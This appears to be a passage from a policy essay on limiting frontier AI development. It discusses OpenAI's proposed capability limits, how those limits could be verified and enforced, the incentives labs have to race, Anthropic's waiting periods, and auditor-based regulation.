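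These are strong objections to using loss alone, which Pachocki didn't propose. Loss may still be a better measure than training computation. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, argued that it is, because much recent progress has come from using computation more efficiently. A limit on training computation misses this progress, while loss captures at least the part that comes from pretraining.

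Verification is harder because OpenAI calculated its figures with internal code, so outsiders cannot check them, and Pachocki concedes that companies' figures are hard to compare, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Pachocki also acknowledges that publishing the figures shows competitors where OpenAI stands. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, knowing where competitors stand makes a race more dangerous. Companies could reduce the problem by giving the figures to embedded evaluators, who would confirm that each was below the limit without revealing by how much.

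Companies need a reason to comply even with a limit that everyone can verify, and facing the same choice repeatedly may give them one. In the payoff table, a company that breaks a mutual agreement to be strict gets 4 instead of 3 in that round. If its rival responds by staying loose, the company then gets 2 instead of 3 in every later round. If the rival notices at once, the company loses its gain by the second round and is behind from the third. If the rival takes a year to notice, the company benefits from cheating for that year. The agreement is weakest when the stakes are highest, because a company that expects its next model to win the race outright has no later rounds to worry about.

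OpenAI's proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits or what governments would do. Companies that agree on such limits also risk breaking antitrust law, and *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) addresses this risk. By 5 December no company had announced a specific limit.

### Rules that resist the pressure

Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable, and it wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. On those figures, it would accept a delay roughly four to six times as long if its rivals had to wait as long too.

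A fixed waiting period for all developers is therefore easier to sustain than one that each developer negotiates separately. Companies also have less to gain from friendly officials when the period is fixed. A country can apply rules on public access to any company that sells to its residents, while its limits on training would bind only developers at home. If Marland requires 30 days of testing, for example, a foreign developer also has to wait before releasing a model there.

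A rule holds up better when someone other than the developer writes the standard. A law that makes companies follow their own frameworks allows every exception the companies include, such as exceptions about competitors. Ball's plan for licensed private auditors would have this weakness at first, because the auditors would mainly check developers against the developers' own frameworks. Ball replies that nobody else yet knows how to write a better standard and that the auditors would learn. That is a fair reason to start with company frameworks, but a law could still require developers to get an auditor's approval before loosening them.

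Under the same law, a regulator could respond openly when a developer releases a model without safeguards. It could apply tests much like those in OpenAI's clause, then relax the rule for every developer or for none. Companies could no longer decide for themselves that a careless rival's release justified weakening their own safeguards.

Ball would also regulate the company instead of the individual model, partly because the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling. A law that covered every powerful model from a large developer would include the Claude models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. It could miss a small company that trained a dangerous model with little computation, so it would also need a capability test.

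These rules cannot restrict access to weights that a foreign developer has already published. A regulator could at least review its restrictions when a comparable open model appears, keep those that still hinder novices, and drop those that only inconvenience biologists.
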